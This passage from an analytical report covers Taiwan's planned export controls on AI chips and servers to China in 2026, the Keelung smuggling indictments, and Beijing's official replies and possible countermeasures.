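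The ban could cause the catastrophe Beijing predicted only if it put large lawful sales at risk. A threshold low enough to cover the RTX Pro 5500 would do that. Taiwanese companies could make up some of the loss by selling to other customers, since TSMC was struggling to meet demand. The Chinese buyers would find it harder to replace the cards. They had ordered more than 3 million while their government was urging them to buy Chinese.

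## Taiwan's plan and Beijing's replies, July to December 2026

By 8 December 2026 Taiwan had still not made unauthorised AI chip exports to China a crime. Its economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, had said publicly that Taiwan would control AI servers and the latest chips, so Beijing had an official statement to respond to instead of anonymous sources. But the Taiwan Affairs Office's reply in November was milder than the one in June, and the countermeasures that Chinese ministries threatened over chips that month were aimed at Washington.

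### The summer review and the "non-red" supply chain

On 29 June, Taiwanese investigators and the coast guard searched 12 sites and questioned six people in a case involving Supermicro servers. They used intelligence from the American Institute in Taiwan, according to *台当局要配合美国对大陆实施芯片禁运？* (2026), an article on the mainland Chinese news site 台海网. If so, this answers the question about American intelligence that the legislator Chung Chia-pin put to the ministry on 17 June.

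Chung questioned Kung again on 1 July and asked for a fuller system to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Kung agreed and said the ministry was reviewing its controls. 台海网, summarising a commentary by a Hong Kong news agency, suspected that Chung was helping the minister announce a policy. That is possible, but Chung had spent June criticising the ministry for being too slow.

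The Hong Kong commentary made one argument that Li Yong and Chen Binhua had not. It said that Taiwan's voluntary help in enforcing an American ban was completely different in nature from the ban itself, and would hurt feelings on the mainland and damage fragile cross-strait relations. This would explain why Beijing might resent a Taiwanese rule that stopped almost no lawful trade. The commentary was less reliable on the law. It said that Taiwan did not control exports of chipmaking equipment to the mainland, although Taiwan already treated China as a restricted area for 12 types of it. It also predicted new legislation fairly soon.

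Beijing's next official reply, on 15 July, addressed a wider policy. Kung had said he wanted five Taiwanese industries to become "non-red", meaning free of Chinese suppliers, and to build closer links with democratic countries. Zhu Fenglian of the Taiwan Affairs Office called this political manipulation that violated the laws of the market. Zhu said the DPP was grovelling to outsiders and that its "foreign masters" would only plunder Taiwan more freely, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *民進黨鼓噪兩岸脫鈎 國台辦批搬起石頭砸自己的腳* (2026). Zhu also repeated Chen's proverb about lifting a rock and dropping it on one's own feet.

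Unlike Chen, Zhu cited figures. Cross-strait trade had reached about $185 billion in the first half of 2026, up 25.3% from a year earlier, and the mainland had bought $133 billion of that from Taiwan. Zhu took this as proof that the two economies were growing closer. The increase also makes the charge of decoupling harder to sustain, since it happened under the government that Zhu accused of cutting off trade.

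### The Keelung indictments

On 24 August prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people over the alleged smuggling of AI servers to China. One worked for Nvidia and two for Supermicro. Prosecutors had mentioned roughly 50 servers in May. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, the case involved 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300, a far more powerful chip than the H200 that Washington had let some Chinese companies buy.

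Prosecutors described the scheme roughly as follows:

1. The defendants said that the servers were for a rented data centre in Taiwan. The site did not have enough rack space, electricity or bandwidth to run them.
2. A senior Nvidia manager surnamed Chang, whom prosecutors called the "core figure", assured other managers that the site had passed inspection, which helped to get the sale approved.
3. The defendants then resold the servers to Chinese buyers, giving false information about who would use them and for what. Some shipments went through Indonesia, Japan or Hong Kong.

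Customs stopped 56 of the servers, and the other 74 reached customers in China. In October, sellers in China were unofficially asking about $3 million for such a server, and at that price the 74 would have been worth more than $200 million. The defendants may have received much less, because prices had risen over the year and middlemen would have taken a share.

Prosecutors asked for five years in prison for four of the nine, including Chang. The Institute for the Study of War describes five years as the maximum for "server-export offenses" under Taiwanese law, but Taiwan had not criminalised the export itself, because China was not yet a restricted area for chips or servers. The allegations are largely about deception, so the charges probably rest on laws against fraud or false documents.

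The case only partly supports the argument for a new law. Prosecutors could evidently seek long sentences without one, but only if the defendants had lied.

### Whether to adopt every American listing

Five days after the indictments, a Taiwan-based researcher argued that Taiwan should review the companies and bodies that the United States had put on its export-control list before 2022 and close the gaps in its own list. The researcher opposed automatically adopting every name on the US list, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026).

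Taiwan's list of restricted buyers would still matter under a ban based on destination. A chip below the performance threshold could go to most Chinese customers, but not to a listed one without permission. A military supplier that Taiwan had never listed could therefore keep buying less powerful chips after the ban began.

Taiwan could follow this advice because the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade committed it only to consult Washington "with a view to" restricting dealings with anyone on the US list, not to copy the list. Reviewing each name would take longer, and smugglers could exploit the delay. But it would give Taipei its own reasons for each listing, and so a better answer when Beijing accused it of taking orders.

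### Kung's announcement in October

In mid-October Kung said that "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones", because of Taiwan's promises in the trade agreement. Taiwan would add AI servers and the latest chips to its controlled exports, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*, which relied on a Bloomberg report. Once the controls took effect, smugglers would face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, under the Foreign Trade Act.

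The headline overstated how final this was. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Weighs Tougher AI Chip Export Controls on China* (2026), published a day earlier, said only that Taiwan was considering tighter restrictions. Kung had publicly committed the government to a direction, which nobody had done in June, but had not brought a rule into force. The words "some of" also left open how closely Taiwan would follow Washington.

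The prison term, too, was already in the Foreign Trade Act, which reserved its severest penalties for exports to restricted areas. For those penalties to apply, Taiwan would have to do more than add servers to its list of strategic high-tech commodities. It would also have to designate China a restricted area for chips and servers, which would turn an administrative offence into a crime.

Prison would also be the main deterrent. The maximum fine is about 3% of the October asking price of a single smuggled server, so a trader who expected to sell dozens could treat it as a business expense.

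Kung's explanation partly supported Beijing's complaint. The minister said Taiwan was matching US rules because of its commitments to the United States, whereas in June the ministry had cited national security and international trends. But those commitments had also gained Taiwan a lower tariff.

### What matching the foreign direct product rule would add

Chuang reported that by early November the economics ministry was planning to align Taiwan's regulations with the US foreign direct product rule, to keep Taiwan from becoming a loophole for transshipment. The US rule already covered advanced chips made in Taiwan, so matching it would probably change who could enforce the controls more than which goods they covered.

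A matching Taiwanese rule would let customs officers in Keelung stop a B300 server bound for Shanghai. If the rule carried criminal penalties, local prosecutors could charge the seller even when every document was accurate.

Taiwan could also apply its controls to goods after they leave the country, as the United States does. A permit system that covers only the first shipment would miss a server that a trader might honestly declare as an export to Japan and later send on to Hong Kong. It was unclear whether Taiwan meant to go that far, and such a rule would be hard to enforce without help from Japanese customs.

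Third, Taiwan could claim control over goods that foreign companies make with Taiwanese technology, as Washington does with American technology. Beijing would have better grounds for objecting to that, since it would extend Taiwan's law to factories abroad. But the ministry said it wanted to stop transshipment through Taiwan, which does not require such a power.

Whenever Washington changed its rule, companies would want Taipei to update its version quickly, because otherwise a sale could be legal under one and a crime under the other. Washington changed its chip controls again less than two weeks after Chuang's report.

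### Zhu Fenglian's reply on 4 November

On 4 November, a reporter asked Zhu about Taiwan's recent statements that it was considering tighter controls on high-tech goods, including advanced chips. Zhu said the DPP was following American policy for political gain and disregarding the interests of local industries and the public. Such moves, Zhu said, obstructed companies' normal operations. Zhu also said the mainland was committed to technological self-reliance and called on companies on both sides to cooperate more, according to Xinhua.

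Zhu's answer on chips was milder than Chen's in June. According to Xinhua's English report, Chen accused the DPP of "recklessly pushing for economic decoupling" to win American support for a "secessionist agenda". Xinhua's English report of Zhu's answer mentions neither independence nor the abuse of judicial measures, although Taiwan's plans for criminal penalties were by then much clearer.

The economic argument had also become more modest. Chen had predicted that Taiwan would lose its core industrial advantages faster. Zhu is reported as saying only that the DPP was neglecting the interests of industry, which is easier to defend because it is not a forecast. Zhu went further than Chen on technology, saying that containment and blockade would never halt the mainland's progress, whereas Chen had spoken only of its continuing breakthroughs. Xinhua added figures for China's computing power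 and an estimate that its core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion) in 2025.

Zhu threatened nothing in Xinhua's account, and neither had Chen.

Some of the change in tone may come from Xinhua's reporting. Its November report paraphrases Zhu on chips without quoting a full sentence, and its English version of Chen's answer had already toned down the Chinese. Zhu still criticized the DPP harshly elsewhere in the briefing, calling it a wrecker of cross-strait peace, a maker of crises and an instigator of war in reply to a question about independence, according to Xinhua's Chinese account. Zhu also offered an incentive, saying that mainland imports of Taiwanese fishery products had risen by 35.5% in the first three quarters and that the mainland had room for more.

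Beijing may also have wanted a quiet month, since Donald Trump was due in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. But that explanation looks weaker given what Chinese ministries said two weeks later about Washington's own chip controls.

### Washington's new rules and Beijing's threat

On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on remote access to American AI technology. It required licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because of a high risk that the chips would end up in China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Washington was also trying to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in other countries' data centres, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia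 scandal*.

Taiwan was not one of the five countries, but its server makers' sales to Southeast Asia had been growing quickly. Those shipments could now need American approval even when the buyer was not Chinese. The companies could therefore lose more lawful business under the new rule than under Taiwan's own plan, which would mostly repeat existing American bans on sales to China.

The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised to take necessary measures. That evening, the Commerce Ministry said China was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going ahead. 每经网, a Chinese business news site, published the ministry's full statement.

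Both statements were about Washington and did not mention Taiwan. The Commerce Ministry issued its threat just as Trump was setting off for Asia, so the summit had not stopped all threats from Beijing.

The contrast with Zhu's answer could mean that Beijing saw Washington as mainly responsible for the controls and Taipei as its assistant, which is how Chinese spokespeople usually describe them. A simpler possible explanation is that the United States had issued a rule, while Taiwan was still discussing one. Beijing's restraint in November is therefore weak evidence of how it would react if Taiwan put its ban into force.

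### Nvidia's review and the ministry's December statement

On 4 December Nvidia said it was re-examining "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" to see whether they complied with US rules. It also delayed a quarterly report because of failures in its financial controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just acknowledged to Congress that smugglers were moving the company's chips abroad, according to Hürriyet Daily News, which drew on AFP. Nvidia's announcement does not show that the shipments were illegal. It came less than four months after prosecutors had indicted an Nvidia manager in Taiwan.

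Taiwan's economics ministry responded on Sunday 6 December. It said it was "reviewing supporting measures to expand export controls on advanced chips", in line with Taiwan's laws and the trade agreement, and working with the United States on servers that reached China through third locations. It gave no details of the wider controls and did not answer AFP's questions.

This sounds more tentative than Kung did in October. "Supporting measures" could mean that the ministry had settled the main policy and was working on permits, customs checks and guidance for companies, or that Taipei had still not decided how far to go.

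After meeting business leaders on 8 December, Kung said that officials had tightened their checks and would punish illegal transshipment severely under the law, and that the Americans had not told Taiwan of any delayed shipments, according to *經濟部擬擴大高階晶片出口管制* (2026), by Taiwan's public broadcaster PTS. Until the new controls took effect, however, smugglers could be imprisoned only if they had also broken another law.

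Jason Chen, chair of the computer maker Acer, said that American supervision had never eased and that companies already checking their customers would see little effect, which did not fit Beijing's description of the businesspeople as victims. Taiwanese technology companies also proposed an official scheme for certifying "non-red" supply chains, an idea Zhu had attacked in July. They may have wanted clear rules more than the exclusion of China, since a certificate would help a company show that it had done its checks.

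PTS also reported a warning that export controls could make Taiwan's growth in 2027 less certain. The economist it quoted, Lin Chang-ching of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, said more cautiously that forecasts might have to be lowered if the industry could not fill its orders. Kung had just put growth for 2026 at 13.28%, the highest in 48 years.

### What was in force by 8 December

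| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US licence requirement for advanced chips and servers going to China, including those made in Taiwan | In force under US law |
| Taiwanese permits for strategic high-tech commodities and for controlled sales to listed buyers such as Huawei and SMIC | In force |
| Taiwan's criminal penalties for unauthorised exports to restricted areas | In force, but for China they covered only 12 types of wafer-making equipment |
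| Changes to Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act | In preparation; Kung said in June that work had begun, and the legislature held a hearing in November |
| Control of AI servers and the latest chips, with up to five years in prison | Announced in October, not in force |
| Alignment with the US foreign direct product rule | Planned, with no start date |

Taiwan had not announced a performance threshold either, so manufacturers could not tell which products the ban would cover beyond those Washington already restricted.

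Zhu's answer of 4 November appears to be Beijing's latest on Taiwan's own plan. The lack of a reply to the December statement means little so far, because the Taiwan Affairs Office usually answers such questions at its Wednesday briefings and the ministry had spoken only two days earlier.

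## Which countermeasures Beijing could take, and which it has taken

No penalty on Taiwan that Beijing tied to the chip plan was reported between June and early December 2026. Chen Binhua announced none in his 17 June answer, which China Today reprinted in full in Chinese from China News Service, and Zhu Fenglian announced none on 4 November in Xinhua's account. Beijing may still have imposed one without announcing it, since Chinese officials can delay a shipment or audit a factory without giving a reason.

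Formal bans are easier to check because the Commerce Ministry publishes them. Global Trade Alert's *China government adds 20 Japanese entities to the Export Control List* (2026), a page in a database of trade measures, records how often the ministry restricted dual-use exports in the first half of the year. None of these restrictions targeted Taiwan.

| Date in 2026 | Target | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
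| 6 January | Military users in Japan | A dispute over Taiwan and Japan's defence policy |
| 24 February | 20 Japanese companies, with 20 more on a watch list | The same dispute |
| 24 April | 7 European entities | Arms sales to Taiwan |
| 22 June | 10 US entities | A US list of "Chinese military companies" |
| 29 June | 20 Japanese entities, with 20 more on a watch list | The same dispute |

The figures for 29 June follow Thomson Reuters' *China adds Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (2026); Global Trade Alert counts 16 additions to the control list. The record is less complete from July onwards. For example, the table omits a listing of 14 EU entities reported in *China expands reporting regime for export control*, by the law firm CMS.

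### Bans on exports to named companies

A listing takes effect on the day the Commerce Ministry publishes it. Announcement No. 23 (2026), which covers the ten US entities, uses the ministry's usual terms, under which exporters must stop at once but can apply for exceptions. It also forbids organisations and individuals in any country from passing on dual-use items that originated in China.

Beijing's latest known use of its export control list against Taiwan was in July 2025, when it listed eight aerospace and shipbuilding entities. It left unclear then whether sellers outside China were also barred from supplying them with restricted Chinese goods. In February it explicitly barred such sales to listed Japanese companies, according to News On AIR's *China Adds 20 Japanese Companies to Export Control List Amid Taiwan Tensions* (2026), so a new Taiwanese listing would probably do the same.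 A listed company could not then lawfully buy Chinese magnets through a dealer in Singapore, though Beijing might never find out if it did.

The eight bought little from China. A server maker would suffer more from a ban, but the mainland might suffer more too. Foxconn, for example, employs a great many people at its mainland plants and could respond by moving more of their work elsewhere.

Beijing has cited arms or separatism when it has used its export control list over Taiwan. Its listing of seven European entities, including the German defence electronics firm Hensoldt, was a rare case of Taiwan-related sanctions on Europe, according to a Reuters report in Daily Asian Age, *China adds 7 EU entities to export control list* (2026).

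### Germanium, quartz and rare earths

The closest thing to economic punishment in the months after Bloomberg's report was a slowdown in Chinese exports of materials to Taiwan. On 20 August Nikkei Asia reported that China was restricting or delaying exports of germanium, quartz and some permanent magnets. Some Taiwanese companies had missed delivery dates and lost orders.

But the delays began too early to be a response to the chip plan. According to a summary by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Nikkei's sources said customs checks had become much longer since 2025, and that the authorities had called in some Chinese suppliers to ask about their customers and shipments. Beijing could have tightened the checks further after June, but nobody in these accounts said it had.

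The delays work through ordinary licensing. An exporter of a controlled material has to tell the Commerce Ministry who the customer is and what the material is for. The ministry can then approve the sale, reject it or delay its decision. Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication* concludes that Beijing may not need an embargo on Taiwan, since it can slow sensitive shipments and let the rest through. That seems right, but the article's other inference is weaker. It infers that China was singling out Taiwan from the fact that all of Nikkei's sources were there, but those sources would have reported delays in Taiwan even if other places faced them too.

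Taiwan's economics ministry said that China was using existing procedures to lengthen approvals and had not introduced a new control. It judged the short-term effects manageable because companies had found other suppliers. A commentary published by the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 replied that this was true of the big chipmakers but not of small manufacturers, and gave figures for each material:

- **Magnets.** China has 94% of the world's capacity for high-performance rare-earth magnets. Japanese ones generally cost 1.5 to 2 times as much, and a military-grade magnet with no Chinese material or equipment behind it can cost up to three times as much.
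- **Germanium.** China refines more than 83% of the supply. Large defence and telecoms companies have already reserved most of what the Canadian and Belgian refiners produce, so a small Taiwanese lens maker would struggle to buy any.
- **Quartz.** Almost all the sand pure enough for chipmaking comes from one mine in the United States and one in Russia, so the commentator thought Taiwan's chipmakers could mostly ignore a Chinese embargo.

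The last point seems to conflict with the account of an executive at a Taiwanese maker of chip equipment, who told Nikkei that the restrictions had added months to delivery times and that high-precision quartz was still hard to find outside China. Both can be true, because China has little of the purest sand but leads in processing quartz, and an equipment maker needs finished parts.

Rare earths could give Beijing more leverage over TSMC itself. In October, TSMC reportedly asked its suppliers to look for alternatives to mainland rare earths. Chen said on 28 October that the reports were inconsistent with the facts, and that China's controls were meant to "regulate exports", not "prohibit exports", according to Global Times' *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives* (2026). Kung Ming-hsin had announced controls on AI servers two weeks earlier,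 and Chen could have used the occasion to warn Taiwan about its chip policy. Chen reassured Taiwanese industry instead, probably because a threat would have given TSMC's suppliers another reason to look for alternatives.

Beijing has also made its mineral controls harder to evade. On 24 June the Commerce Ministry issued a notice on how it handles reports of violations, according to CMS. The notice came a week after Chen's answer on the chip plan, but it covers strategic minerals in general.

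### Tariffs under the 2010 trade pact

Under the 2010 Economic Cooperation Framework Agreement (ECFA), China cut tariffs on an "early harvest" list of 539 Taiwanese products. When Beijing suspends a cut, mainland importers pay the normal tariff again and the product becomes less competitive.

China has withdrawn ECFA's lower tariff rates from 146 products, according to Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council (台灣大紀元, *ECFA簽署16年 台灣出口投資加速脫中*, June 2026). The withdrawal took effect for 12 products in January 2024 and for the other 134 in June 2024, so Beijing had apparently not suspended any more in the two years since.

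Ending the remaining tariff cuts would be a poor way to punish Taiwan over chips. Chips and computers already enter China duty-free under a separate World Trade Organization agreement, so the cost would fall on makers of goods such as chemicals, machinery and textiles. The cuts also cover less trade than they used to. Exports under the early-harvest list fell to $13.1 billion in 2025, according to 中央社's *ECFA簽署16年 陸委會：兩岸經貿出現結構性改變* (2026), whereas the mainland bought about ten times that much from Taiwan in the first half of 2026 alone.

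### Inspections of companies and penalties on people

Local officials can open tax audits, land-use inquiries and safety inspections against Taiwanese companies with mainland factories under ordinary law, without mentioning politics. The best-known recent case was in October 2023, when the authorities inspected Foxconn's tax affairs in two provinces and its land use in two others. Foxconn's founder, Terry Gou, was then running for president of Taiwan, and many people there took the inspections as pressure on him to withdraw. A similar inquiry into a server maker would hurt it quickly, but would also undermine Beijing's promise of a "stable, open" environment for Taiwanese investors.

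Beijing can also punish individuals. It has put Taiwanese politicians on a list of "diehard" separatists, whom it bars from the mainland and threatens with prosecution. In October 2025 police in Chongqing opened an investigation into Puma Shen, a DPP legislator, for alleged secession. Such measures have little practical effect on people who stay away from China, but they would be much more serious for an engineer who works there.

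### The exit and entry rules of September 2026

This is why new Chinese rules on leaving the country, which took effect on 15 September, worried Taipei. Article 4 applies to Chinese citizens, and the authorities may stop those who have broken rules on export control or technology transfer from leaving if the violation could endanger the security of China's industry or technology. Chinese law treats Taiwanese people as Chinese citizens.

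Shen Yu-chung, deputy head of the Mainland Affairs Council, said the day before that Taiwanese businesspeople and semiconductor workers on the mainland were at high risk. He also objected to Article 3, which requires travellers to hand over documents and electronic data when officials ask, and to Article 6. Under Article 6, officials need not tell people why they cannot leave, or how to appeal, if doing so could affect national security or an investigation, according to the Taiwanese site 台灣好新聞. Focus Taiwan's Japanese edition reported that chip and high-tech specialists were one of five groups Shen considered at risk. Taipei did not raise its travel alert, according to Focus Taiwan's *MAC official warns of travel risks to China amid new rules* (2026).

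China's immigration agency said the rules would not affect normal business or tourism. An unnamed professor at China People's Police University argued that Article 4 applies only when someone has both broken a rule and put national security at risk. Zhu told Taiwanese people in August that they need not worry. These assurances all appear in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026). They do not address Shen's point about Article 6, because if officials refuse to give a traveller reasons, the traveller cannot show that either condition is unmet.

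Only the timing links the rules to Taiwan's export plan. Beijing had announced them by 5 August, less than two months after Bloomberg's report, but Shen attributed them to the Communist Party's coming leadership changes and its wish for stability at home. Western coverage of the rules was mostly about Chinese technology staff.

Taiwan wants to punish people who send chips to China, while Article 4 concerns people who break China's own controls, for instance by taking restricted technology out of the country. A Taiwanese manager who turned down a Chinese customer's order because of Taipei's ban would not obviously have broken Article 4, but one who moved a production line and the know-how to run it from Suzhou to Taiwan might have.

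### How Beijing treated American and Japanese companies

On 9 June 2026, China's Foreign Ministry promised to "do what is necessary" after Washington added Alibaba and other companies to its list of firms it says help China's military. On 22 June, the Commerce Ministry banned dual-use exports to ten US entities, and the Finance Ministry barred Chinese government bodies from buying products made by 46 US companies.

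The ten companies include the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, the vehicle maker Oshkosh Defense, and MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build an American rare-earth industry. Beijing left out Nvidia and Apple, much as it left out TSMC and Foxconn in 2025. It seems to prefer companies with military ties, which are easier to target on security grounds and employ few people in China.

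The Commerce Ministry's notice cited only national security and non-proliferation. Three days later, when a reporter asked, the ministry named the American list as a cause and said China had "no choice but to take countermeasures", according to its English transcript of 25 June (MOFCOM, 2026). Such a notice can therefore leave out the real trigger, which makes it slightly more plausible that the 2025 ban on Taiwanese entities was partly about chips. However, the ministry's spokesperson gave separatism as the reason for that ban.

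China has treated Japan more harshly. The dispute grew out of Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae's suggestion in November 2025 that Japan might respond militarily to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. In January 2026, China banned dual-use exports that could strengthen Japan's military. The Chinese Foreign Ministry says the aim is to contain Japan's "remilitarization" and an alleged attempt to get nuclear weapons.

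That ban depends on the country and the use, so an exporter has to consider what any Japanese customer might do with the goods, even if the customer isn't on a list. Taiwan's plan would also move away from lists of names.

Beijing then kept adding pressure on Japan, listing parts of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Kawasaki Heavy Industries and Fujitsu. It also placed new restrictions on rare-earth magnets for Japan, while its total magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, 2026). In September it put a 99.2% import duty on high-purity dichlorosilane, a chemical used to make the thin films inside chips, according to Fortune's *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (2026). Japan is the leading producer of the chemical.

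### Why Beijing may have held back

No Chinese official has explained why Beijing did not punish Taiwan over the plan. The explanations below are inferences from Beijing's other behaviour, and some fit it much better than others.

The simplest explanation for why Beijing had not retaliated is that Taipei had not yet imposed the ban. Chen began with "if the report is true", and in November Zhu was still answering a question about controls that Taipei was considering. Beijing acted against US companies only after Washington had published its list. Japan is the main counterexample, because Beijing retaliated there over a prime minister's remarks. But those remarks were about going to war over Taiwan, which matters far more to Beijing than server exports. The explanation also doesn't account for why Beijing didn't threaten a penalty, which might have been most useful while Taipei was still deciding.

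Beijing may also have seen little at stake, since a Taiwanese ban that used the American threshold would block few purchases that Chinese companies can still lawfully make. It could not easily say so after predicting that the ban would do serious damage. But Beijing sometimes retaliates even when little trade is at stake. It did so within two weeks after the United States added Alibaba to its list of "Chinese military companies", which mainly keeps firms out of Pentagon contracts that Alibaba was unlikely to win.

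China's dependence on Taiwanese chips is a good reason not to punish TSMC. Chinese phone and car makers buy chips from Taiwan that they could not quickly replace, and Chen's reassuring answer about rare earths fits a government that wants this trade to continue. But Beijing could have penalised shipyards, chemical companies or politicians without risking its chip supply, so dependence better explains why it would spare TSMC than why it punished nobody. Dependence also has not stopped China from delaying materials for Taiwan's makers of chip equipment.

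Some evidence from early June suggests that Beijing wanted calm with Washington after the May summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. On 4 June the Commerce Ministry's He Yongqian criticised new American chip restrictions but made no threats, and at the same briefing described a planned exchange of tariff cuts as a right step by Washington, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

Beijing's later actions count against the idea that it held back on Taiwan to keep relations with Washington calm. It punished the US companies five days after Chen's mild answer about Taiwan. On 17 November, days before another meeting between Xi and Trump, it threatened countermeasures over American curbs on remote access to AI chips, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). A government anxious not to upset Washington would more likely have spared the Americans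 and punished Taipei. At most, the wish for calm may have kept the measures small. Even in its November threat, the Commerce Ministry asked Washington to return to "consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

Finally, Beijing may have hoped to win over Taiwanese companies and voters. Chen and Zhu both followed their criticism with appeals to business. Taiwan held local elections on 28 November, and Xi had met the leader of the Kuomintang in April. New penalties on Taiwanese industry could have embarrassed the Kuomintang, which argues for better relations with the mainland.

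But elections have not always restrained Beijing. It announced the first suspension of ECFA tariff cuts about three weeks before Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, and the inspections of Foxconn came during the same campaign. The invitations are also weak evidence, because the Taiwan Affairs Office makes them almost every time it criticises the DPP. If the November vote held Beijing back, that reason no longer applied by December, when Taiwan's controls were still not in force.
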